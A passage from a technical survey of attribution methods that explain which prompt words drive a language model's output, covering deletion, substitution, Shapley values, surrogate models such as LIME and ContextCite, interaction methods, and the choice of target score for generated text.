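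Newer models also tolerate a lot of deletion. In 2026, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* tested prompts that contain worked examples of a task. An automatic search removed 65% of the characters on average without changing the content of the output. The figure ranged from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the one-word question "did", since a capable model may not need several examples of the same task.

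In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed articles, prepositions and other grammatical words from the questions in five benchmarks. The questions became about 15 tokens shorter, but answers became longer, by an average of 18 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy also fell. An analyst who compared newly generated answers would therefore be measuring this change in length along with any effect of the missing content. Deleting one word presumably has a much smaller effect, since the experiment removed many at once. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) cites evidence that large numbers of blank or masked tokens also lower accuracy.

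### Making absence familiar

One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every example to each training batch, with at least half of its tokens removed and the correct label kept. This raised accuracy on inputs with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method then made almost no difference. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. Feng and colleagues had instead rewarded the model for being uncertain about the shortened inputs. The average shortened question then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, still fewer than most people would need.

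In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to reconstruct text in which random tokens have been masked, so a masked token is an ordinary input for it. They score a token by how much the answer's logit falls when the mask replaces that token. On benchmarks, the model comes within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But this kind of training can't help explain a model that already exists, because a retrained copy is a different model and its scores may not apply to the original.

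Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They describe an image classifier that found a brain tumour in a scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on damaged and intact inputs, and fit a simple linear correction to the logits. The correction reduced the bias in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions.

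The correction takes little compute, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for explanations. It is trained to map the model's output for a damaged input back to its output for the intact one, whether or not the missing words mattered. It can therefore remove an average skew, but it can't separate the effect of an input's strangeness from the effect of lost information in a particular case. It also needs a short list of possible answers, because the full version for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion parameters to fit.

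### Substituting a near synonym

Replacing a word with another real word usually keeps the sentence natural, and some evidence suggests that this makes measurements more dependable. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used several models to rewrite inputs in natural language and found that the resulting evaluations of attribution methods agreed, while those from other ways of replacing tokens did not. A near synonym seems the safest replacement because it changes so little. The nearest-neighbour swaps of Rauba and colleagues keep the change small in the same way.

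Replacing a word with a synonym makes the test much narrower. Changing "senior" to "high-ranking" doesn't change the official's rank. A model that ignores rank completely would therefore keep its answer, but so would a model that treats rank as decisive and understands both expressions perfectly. "Senior" scores zero for both models. The better a model understands synonyms, the less this test can reveal about whether it relies on their shared meaning.

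A large score is still useful because it can show that the model reacts to wording that should be irrelevant, as it would if liability depended on whether the prompt said "senior" or "high-ranking". To test whether seniority matters, the analyst has to change it, for example by substituting "junior". The analyst has to choose that contrast in advance, since an automatic search for the closest word won't supply it.

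### Averaging over plausible words

An analyst can try many replacements for a word and give more weight to those that fit the sentence. Kim and colleagues used BERT to estimate how likely each replacement was to appear in the gap. Replacing the comma in the film review with "a" left the probability of a positive rating at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowered that probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a much lower chance of appearing there, so it counted for less in the average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

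Averaging also gave sensible scores to words whose effect depends on the alternatives. In one negative review, "bit" softened the word "disappointing", and the method counted it as evidence against the negative rating. Likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher. The older method missed this effect because it compared "bit" only with a padding token.

Averaging did much worse in Hase and colleagues' comparison, where it was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best removal method. The difference may come from how much text was removed. Kim and colleagues scored one token at a time, whereas Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of the text. When most of a review is gone, BERT has to fill in the missing text, and fluent replacements can easily point to the wrong label.

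*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts the idea to models that generate text. It replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and measures how far the probability of the next token falls. If the fall is large, it raises the importance scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the scores of the others, then repeats the process. Zhao and Shan report better results than seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Two other sources of replacement words performed poorly, so the quality of the replacements evidently matters.

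*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does without a second model and takes the weights from the model under study. Its score compares the probability of the response y given the full prompt with its probability when the value of one token is left open:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v w_v \; p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, the prompt in the denominator has v in place of token i, and w_v is the probability that v belongs there given the rest of the prompt. The model can't report w_v directly, but Bayes' rule gives it in terms of next-token probabilities:

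$$w_v \;\propto\; p(v \mid x_{<i}) \; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

Each candidate word v for the gap is weighted by the probability of v after the words before the gap, multiplied by the probability of the words after the gap once v is in place. The weights are then scaled to add up to one. For instance, "president" is a likely word after "The", but "official approved the payment" is a very unlikely continuation of "The president", so "president" gets a tiny weight.

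Suppose only "senior", "government" and "junior" fit before "official", with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the probabilities of "Yes" with these words are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, the weighted average is 0.70, and the score of "senior" is log(0.80/0.70), or about 0.13. A negative score would mean the response is less likely with the actual word than with the average replacement.

The original word is part of the average, which limits the score. The denominator is at least the original word's weight times p(y | x), so the score cannot exceed the logarithm of one divided by that weight. If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90% likely, its score is at most 0.11, however much the model uses the word. The method therefore measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt. The near-synonym problem can also return here. If the only words that fit are "senior", "top" and "high-ranking", the score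 shows little about how seniority affects the output.

The paper tests eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. In most of the newer models, tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to predict from context. One exception was "police" in a story about a police officer examining clues. It scored near zero for a small Llama model, even though the model gave "customs" and "security" higher probabilities. The response was about a doorknob, and the kind of officer evidently had little effect on it.

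Another prompt began with "Passage", which the same model splits into two tokens, "Pass" and "age". The second token had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", the ending of "Sentence", above it. Changing the whole word to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, but so did changing it to "Passentence". So a score can lead to a useful change in a prompt, but the replacements a model ranks highly may not be words.

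The method usually beat or came close to five competitors, including ordinary occlusion and ReAGent, on four standard faithfulness tests with six of the models. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. One of the tests replaces high-scoring tokens, which probably favours a method that also replaces tokens.

Computing the score exactly takes one run for every vocabulary entry at every position in the prompt, or two million runs for a 40-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000. It also requires the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which are easy to get from a model on one's own computer but not from a typical commercial API. The paper suggests adding up only the most probable replacements to save time. Kim and colleagues had already done something similar by ignoring words with a probability below 0.00001.

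## Removing many combinations of words: Shapley values and fitted surrogates

Removing one word at a time can't show how words work together. In the translation prompt, the model needs both "French" and "black" to write "noir". In another prompt, a user asks, "The cake contains walnuts and cashews. Is it safe for someone with a nut allergy?", and either "walnuts" or "cashews" is enough for the model to answer "No". For simplicity, suppose that each answer has a probability of 1 when the prompt contains enough of these words and 0 otherwise.

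| | Nut prompt (either word is enough) | Translation prompt (both words needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Probability with only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each word from single removals | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

Removing only "walnuts" or only "cashews" doesn't change the answer, so single removals give both words a score of 0, even though removing both would change it. In the translation prompt, single removals give each word a score of 1, which is the double counting noted earlier.

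To compute Shapley values, the analyst instead starts with neither word, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes. In the nut prompt, whichever word comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. In the translation prompt, whichever word comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each again gets ½. The scores now add up to 1, but they are the same for a prompt in which either word is enough and a prompt in which both are needed. A user can't tell from a score of ½ whether deleting "walnuts" would change the answer.

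The interaction term does separate the two prompts. If v is the probability of the answer and A and B are the words, it is

$$I(A, B) = v(\{A, B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The term is zero if the words' separate effects add up, negative if the words partly duplicate each other, and positive if their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

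Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a language model the members are words, sentences or documents, and v(S) is the target score when the prompt keeps only the members in the set S. With n members, the value of member i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three words, the change from adding a word has weight 1/3 when that word comes first, 1/6 after each of the other two words alone, and 1/3 after both.

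This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the target score for the full prompt minus the score with every member removed.
- Symmetry: two members that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a member that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if the target score is the sum of two scores, each member's value is the sum of its values for those two.

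Because the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer, linearity lets an analyst compute Shapley values for each answer token and sum them to explain the whole answer. Efficiency is the same kind of guarantee as the completeness of integrated gradients. None of the axioms requires a word's Shapley value to predict the effect of removing that word.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on how the score of each set differs from the score of its complement, the set of all the other members. This explains the tie between the two prompts. In both, having both words scores 1 more than having neither, and having one word scores the same as having the other. Since these differences are the same in both prompts, the Shapley values are too, and more computation would not break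 the tie.

### Estimating the values from a sample

An exact calculation requires scoring every set of words. There are 1,024 sets for 10 words, over a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100. Most of these sets also leave only fragments of the prompt, which makes the out-of-distribution problem worse than for single removals.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, cite a standard bound under which halving the error takes about four times as many samples. They also note that no unbiased method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about v.

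Methods that make such assumptions often do much better. Fumagalli and colleagues compared several methods on the small language model DistilBERT with 14 inputs, using 1,440 evaluations instead of the 16,384 needed for an exact calculation. Random orders gave a mean squared error of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. LeverageSHAP, which obtains the values from a linear regression, reduced this to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. Their own method, OddSHAP, fits only the part of the function that affects Shapley values and reached 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight datasets, although RegressionMSR had a lower error on DistilBERT, at 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The theory behind OddSHAP also explains why the old technique of scoring every sampled set together with its complement works.

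Ye and Yoganarasimhan want to pay the writers of documents that a model summarises. Removing one document at a time would be a poor basis for payment, because two documents with the same useful information would each get about zero. To save computation, their method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents with similar embeddings, computes Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its documents. They tested it on 48 queries about Amazon products, each with eight reviews, so an exact calculation took 255 summaries per query. Cluster Shapley needed fewer evaluations for a given accuracy than sampling random orders or a regression method called Kernel SHAP. Paying every review equally was off by more than 150% on average, and paying by relevance to the query was off by more than 30%.

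Shapley values are naturally suited to payments, because the total has to be divided. Two reviewers who wrote the same thing should presumably share the money. But the half share is misleading for an engineer who wants to know which review to delete.

### LIME and ContextCite

An analyst can also fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates how the language model's output changes when parts of the input are missing, and draw the explanation from it. LIME, from 2016, is the best-known method of this kind. As Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain in *ContextCite*, LIME removes random sets of features, records the outputs, and fits a linear formula with one weight per feature. It gives more influence to inputs close to the original, so the formula describes the model's behaviour near that input.

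Kernel SHAP is LIME with the influence chosen so that the weights equal the Shapley values. With 10 features, a prompt that keeps one or nine of them gets an influence of 0.1, and a prompt that keeps five gets about 0.0014. The regression therefore depends most on prompts that are nearly complete or nearly empty.

ContextCite applies the surrogate idea to generated text. It looks for the parts of a supplied context, such as a web article, that led a model to write a particular statement. The procedure starts by splitting the context into sources, usually sentences. It then deletes a random selection of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half, and computes the probability p of the original statement given what remains. After repeating this for, say, 32 random selections, it fits

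$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

where mᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the source's score. The left-hand side replaces the probability because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, and a linear formula can.

With 98 sentences and 32 measurements, ordinary regression would have no unique solution. ContextCite uses the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is usually the case. The number of measurements needed then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

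Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering question answering and news summaries. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, text similarity and single removals, and more runs, up to 256, could improve it. The sources it found were also more influential than those Kernel SHAP found, especially with few runs. When the context contained a planted malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

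These scores concern what caused a statement, so a high-scoring source may not support that statement. If the model bases a statement on a misreading of a sentence, that sentence should score highly. A sentence that does support the statement can score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

The surrogate's main weakness is its linear formula, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect fails when many sources repeat the same information, as "walnuts" and "cashews" do in the nut prompt. A linear formula fitted to the four probabilities of the nut prompt gives each word a weight of ½, and so does one fitted to the translation prompt. However, the formula's predictions are wrong by 0.25 for all four versions of each prompt. Having this error to check is a practical advantage over reporting Shapley values alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few deletions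 to test the surrogate's predictions before trusting its scores. The predictions were less accurate for single words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more.

ContextCite also needs the probability of a given statement under an altered prompt, which many commercial APIs don't supply, and 32 runs per answer may be too many for some applications. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates single removals with less compute, for instance by using a smaller model as a stand-in or by scoring large blocks of text before their parts. It reports better trade-offs between accuracy and compute than its baselines, which include ContextCite. But it treats ContextCite as an approximation of single removals, although the two methods estimate different quantities. In the nut prompt, a perfect single-removal method gives 0 and a linear fit gives ½, so a comparison based on single removals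 would count the linear fit as wrong.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims for finer detail, such as the source of one number in an answer. The method stores every token of the context together with an embedding of the text before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored entries with the most similar preceding text, which then vote on the next token. Exact Shapley values for such a vote take relatively little computation, and the language model doesn't have to run again on altered prompts. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% on two benchmarks. However, a stored token can get a positive value only if it is the same as the token in the answer, so "black" could never get credit for "noir". The method is good for finding where a copied name or number appears, but its values describe the vote rather than the language model.

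### Recovering interactions

Adding interaction terms to the surrogate would separate the nut prompt from the translation prompt, but the number of possible terms makes this difficult. A 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make the search feasible for about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. They write the score of every possible masked prompt as a sum of terms, one for each group of words:

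$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The coefficient F(T) is the importance of the group T. In both the nut and translation prompts, each single word has a coefficient of −¼. The pair has a coefficient of −¼ in the nut prompt and +¼ in the translation prompt.

Scoring only some of the masked prompts mixes the coefficients into sums. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. Whether shifting the pattern of masks flips that coefficient's sign depends on which words are in its group. SPEX takes the shifts from an error-correcting code, so it can identify the group even when the measurements are noisy.

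One of Kang and colleagues' examples is the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is a positive word. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rating is 1 (positive) with both words or neither, and 0 (negative) with only one. Single removals then give each word a score of 1, and Shapley values give each word 0. Only the interaction term, which is 2, shows that the two negatives cancel.

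SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked prompts up to 20% better than methods without interactions, but it took about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they split on one word and then on others that matter given that word. ProxySPEX fits a series of trees to the outputs for random masks and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

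ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more accurate on average than a sparse linear model like ContextCite's, and it kept improving with more runs after the linear model had stopped. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier results in which SHAP values predicted the outputs worse than guessing the average every time. This fits the earlier point that contributions are a poor guide to effects. However, ProxySPEX could miss a pair like the idealised version of "never fails", because neither word has a coefficient by itself and the tree adds one word at a time.

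A tree model only approximates the language model, so its interactions may differ from the language model's. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also start from trees, but then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of several kinds. The correction doesn't always help. For groups of up to k words out of n, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. With 100 words and groups of three, it would need well over 10,000 runs.

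Even a correct list of interactions may explain little. A reader can easily understand a pair such as "never fails", but not a list of 200 coefficients, some for groups of four or five words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers find complex combinations of words hard to interpret. It also questions the human annotations that Kang and colleagues used as a check, because the annotators marked separate items rather than combinations.

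### When every set gets a fresh random answer

All of these methods treat v(S) as a fixed number, which it is when v(S) is the probability of a given answer. An analyst who can see only the model's text, not its probabilities, has to generate a new answer for each set and score it, for instance by its similarity to the original answer. The same set can then get a different score each time.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the Shapley efficiency axiom fails when the same set of words can get a different score each time it is evaluated. When the Shapley values are summed, the score of each set containing some but not all of the words is added and subtracted in amounts that cancel only if the score is the same each time.

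Take a made-up prompt that lists two symptoms, "fever" and "rash", and asks for a diagnosis. Answers to the full prompt always score 1, answers with neither symptom score 0, and answers with only "rash" score 0.4. The answer with only "fever" happens to score 0.7 during the calculation for "fever" and 0.5 during the calculation for "rash". The values are then

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.4) = 0.65$$

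$$\phi_{\text{rash}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.45$$

They add up to 1.10, although there is only 1 to divide.

Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and the null player axiom as satisfied, but only conditionally. A word gets a value of zero if adding it leaves every observed score unchanged. When the model's answers are random, this rarely happens, even for a word that has no influence on the model. The guarantee therefore holds but is of little use for identifying irrelevant words.

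Caching restores efficiency. The software stores each set's score the first time and reuses it, which also reduces calls for 10 features from 10,240 to 1,024. If it stores 0.7 for "fever" alone, the values are 0.65 and 0.35, and if it stores 0.5, they are 0.55 and 0.45. Both pairs add up to exactly 1, and a reader cannot tell from either pair that another run would have produced different values. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is.

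Even with caching, an irrelevant word can get a nonzero value. The prompts with and without the word have separate stored answers, which can differ by chance. The axioms still hold for the table of stored scores.

Generating several answers for each set and averaging their scores reduces the noise. Averaging doesn't restore efficiency if the software generates new answers each time it evaluates a set, though it does make the discrepancy smaller. Storing the averages would solve both problems but require more model calls.

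Noise affects some of these measures more than others. Suppose each set's score has an independent random error with variance σ². A single removal subtracts one score from another, so its variance is 2σ². A Shapley value for two words combines four scores with weights of ½ and has a variance of σ². The interaction term adds and subtracts the same four scores at full weight, so its variance is 4σ², and the corresponding term for three words has a variance of 8σ². So the terms that best distinguish the nut prompt from the translation prompt are the hardest to measure when answers are random.

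Naudot and colleagues tried their variants on GPT-4.1-mini, with lists of symptoms and a temperature of 0.2. They compared each variant with uncached Shapley values as the number of symptoms changed. The cached values stayed closest to this standard, while single removals fluctuated much more. The standard itself depended on random draws, so the comparison shows how well the methods agree, not which is right. They also tested a version that needs fewer calls, about 64 for 10 features, because it computes Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring features. Its stability was between that of the cached values and single removals. Because the software never removes words from different windows together, this version would miss an interaction between words that are far apart, such as "French" and "black".

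### A trained surrogate for text-only access

LIME and ContextCite fit a new surrogate for every prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains one in advance for a given model and type of task, using only the model's prompts and answers.

Rezaee and colleagues first train a network to give each pair of prompt and answer an energy, a number that is low when the two fit together. The network learns to tell genuine pairs from false ones, such as part of a prompt next to part of an answer to a different prompt. Other false pairs contain answers from people or other models, so that the network also learns the style of the model in question. They then train a second network, the interpreter, to select prompt sentences for a chosen sentence of the answer. The interpreter learns to make the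 energy low for the selected sentences and high for the rest, with a penalty for selecting too many.

Training the interpreter takes 20,000 queries to the language model, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. A text-only version of LIME needed 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the interpreter uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts.

To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues generated new answers from the selected sentences alone and from the prompt without them. Another model judged whether each new answer still implied the chosen sentence. The result is the score with only the selected sentences minus the score without them, so higher is better. On short biographies written from lists of facts, the interpreter scored 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.228 for Gemma-2-9B. LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.131 and 0.250, while random selections scored −0.244 and −0.283.

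The paper says that the interpreter beats the models' own explanations, but its figures support this only for Llama, whose explanations of its own answers scored 0.066. Gemma's scored 0.289, more than either method. The results also depend heavily on the test. When Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity between sentence embeddings instead, the interpreter scored 0.023 for both models, while matching similar strings scored 0.240 and 0.247. They attribute this to shared wording, which is plausible for biographies that repeat the facts they were given. Still, string matching is a serious competitor on this task, even though it does not model the language model.

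Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational. The interpreter learns mainly from which sentences tend to occur together, although optional training rounds query the language model with parts of the prompt missing. If a request usually comes with a particular kind of answer, the interpreter may select that request even when removing it would not change the answer.

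## Choosing which part of a generated answer to explain

Choosing the target score is easy for a classifier. If a model gives each film review a probability of being positive, the analyst explains that probability. When a model generates the answer "Le chien est noir", it makes four predictions, and the analyst can explain any one of them or the probability of the whole sentence. The model's own earlier words can also receive part of the importance, because "Le chien est" is part of the input when the model predicts "noir".

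### Five choices

Nguyen argues that importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things:

- The score: a token's logit, log-probability or probability, for example.
- What stays fixed: a fixed token remains in the input but doesn't vary. In integrated gradients, it keeps its real embedding along the whole path.
- The target output: one token, a phrase or the whole answer.
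- The generation process: most models write from left to right, but some fill in masked positions over several rounds.
- The eligible tokens: those that may receive importance.

For the film-review classifier, only the score takes much thought. For the translation, Nguyen distinguishes three settings:

| Target | Eligible tokens | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Which earlier words helped to predict "noir" |
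| "noir" | The prompt only, with "Le chien est" fixed | Which prompt words led to "noir", given the words already written |
| "Le chien est noir" | The prompt only, with the answer fixed | Which prompt words made the whole answer likely |

In Nguyen's illustration, most of the importance falls on "Le chien est" in the first setting and on "black" in the second. Both results are reasonable, because "Le chien est" makes a masculine French adjective likely and "black" determines which one.

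Holding "Le chien est" fixed can hide the influence of "French" in the prompt. These words already show that the answer is in French, so the model might write "noir" even if "French" were removed. "French" could then score near zero, although without it the model would probably never have begun with "Le". Scoring the whole answer captures this influence. If removing "French" lowers the probability of "Le" from 0.90 to 0.05 and leaves the later probabilities unchanged, the log-probability of the answer falls from −0.40 to −3.30, all because of its first word.

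*DeltaTrace* divides the change in a whole-answer score among the prompt tokens by working backwards through the network, much as a gradient calculation does. For each operation, it uses the change in output between the masked and original prompts divided by the change in input, rather than the slope at one point. In the saturation example, this rule gives x the full change of 1, as integrated gradients does. The token scores add up to the measured change in the answer's log-probability, and a negative score means the token made the answer less likely.

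An analyst can also try to explain the generation process. If a model that fills in masked positions over several rounds completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the analyst might want to know which round determined that answer. Nguyen suggests scoring the importance of rounds instead of words, by disturbing one round at a time and measuring the change in the answer's log-probability.

### Importance on the model's own words

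Nguyen measured how much importance goes to generated tokens by having OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of factual questions, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used integrated gradients to divide the logit of each answer token among all the tokens before it. By absolute value, earlier answer tokens received 29% of the importance on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, 10%. The other 36% went to the markers that separate the parts of a chat. Much of that went to the marker at the start, which tends to receive a lot of importance although it carries no content.

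The 29% applies to short answers. The first token of an answer has no answer tokens before it, and the sixteenth has only 15, so the share would probably be higher in longer answers.

Nguyen then held the earlier answer tokens fixed and repeated the calculation. This changed the order of the prompt tokens as well as redistributing the missing 29% among them. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, only 56% of the top five tokens were the same.

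A small formula shows how this can happen. Let the score be 0.6a + bg, where a and b are prompt words, g is a generated word, and each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. If all three rise from 0 to 1 together, integrated gradients assigns 0.6 to a and splits the product equally, assigning 0.5 each to b and g. If g stays at 1 while a and b rise, b gets 1 and a still gets 0.6. So a ranks above b in the first calculation and below it in the second. Some of the reordering that Nguyen measured may also be numerical error, given how far the integrated gradients attributions were from adding up to the correct totals on this mixture-of-experts model.

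Confusing the two settings can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Nguyen describes an analyst investigating a claim that a model made up in a summary. Suppose the summary of a company report contains "It was founded in 1984", but the year appears nowhere in the report. The analyst computes importance scores for "1984" over the report and the summary so far. Most of the importance falls on "It was founded in" and very little on the report, so the analyst concludes that the report had nothing to do with the error.

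Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. "Founded in" rightly gets a high score because it makes a year likely, but almost any year could follow it. The report may still have led the model to 1984, perhaps by mentioning a thirtieth anniversary in 2014. To look for such a passage, the analyst should hold the summary fixed and score only the report. The source of the error determines whether the remedy lies in how the model generates text or in a passage of the report. Even the corrected scores wouldn't show why the model brought up the founding, because the analyst computes them with "It was founded in" held fixed.

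### Logit, log-probability and probability

After settling on "noir" as the target, the analyst still has to choose a score for it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "noir" and "blanc" (white), and p is the probability of "noir". If the logit of "noir" rises slightly while that of "blanc" stays the same, the three usual scores rise at these rates:

| Score | Slope | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
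|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | about 0.01 |

The log-probability therefore flattens at high confidence, as the probability does. The order of the prompt words can change too, because they usually affect both logits. For an input number x and a target token y, the slope of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x} - \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}$$

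The sum is the average effect on all logits, weighted by probability. Suppose a small change to "French" raises the logits of "noir" and "blanc" at a rate of 3 each, while a small change to "black" raises "noir" at a rate of 2 and leaves "blanc" unchanged. For the logit of "noir", "French" ranks first, with 3 against 2. For the log-probability of "noir", when both words have probability 0.5, "black" ranks first with 1, and "French" gets 0 because it raises both logits equally.

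Nguyen compared the three scores on the same 120 questions. The rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

The last figure is surprising, because at any single point the gradients of the probability and the log-probability give the same ranking of the inputs. The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by p, which is the same for every input. The rankings can differ only because integrated gradients averages over many points with different values of p. For example, suppose a path has two points, where p is 0.01 and then 0.5. The log-probability slope for word A is 4 at the first point and 0 at the second, and for word B it is 0 and then 1. The average slope of the log-probability is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, but the average slope of the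 probability is 0.02 for A and 0.25 for B, so the order is reversed.

Plain gradients and single-word removals each rank words the same way whether the analyst uses probability or log-probability. With single removals, the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on both scales. The choice does matter for methods that combine results from many different inputs, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Using the logit instead of probability or log-probability can matter for all of these methods.

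### Why this token and not another

Another option is to explain why the model preferred one token to another. The contrastive score is the difference between their logits. At a temperature of 1, it equals the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

Using the difference between two tokens' logits as the score removes the choice between logit and log-probability, because the difference is the same for both. With logits of 5 for "noir" and 3 for "brun", the score is 2, so "noir" is about 7.4 times as likely as "brun".

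Which words should matter depends on the alternative to the word the model wrote. If the model wrote "noir" and the alternative is "brun", the important word should be "black". If the alternative is "noire", the feminine form, the important word should be "chien", which is masculine. If the alternative is the English word "black", the important words should be those that show the answer is in French. Nguyen credits a 2022 paper by Yin and Neubig with showing that such contrasts give different and more interpretable scores than explaining a token by itself.

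Finding a suitable alternative is harder in practice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. Four language models proposed the first token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two models shared. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the answer back on a correct course. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, so that the model was clearly more likely to produce the wrong token.

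Only 17% of the failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, met these conditions. The figure was about 20% for coding and for following instructions, and 41% for mathematics. Tan and colleagues found the scores informative for some of the qualifying failures but not all. The conditions are strict, but the low figures suggest that many mistakes don't result from a choice between two tokens. For example, if an agent starts with a bad plan, changing a single word may not be enough to fix it.

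### Scoring the whole next-token distribution

Sometimes no token stands out as the one to explain. Liu and colleagues had a small Llama model translate lines from Dante's *Inferno*. The model gave "world" a high probability as the translation of "mondo", but for the phrase "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" it spread its probability over several words that each began a different phrasing. Choosing one of those words to explain would be arbitrary. Their method, Fisher Scope, scores each prompt token by its effect on the entire next-token distribution.

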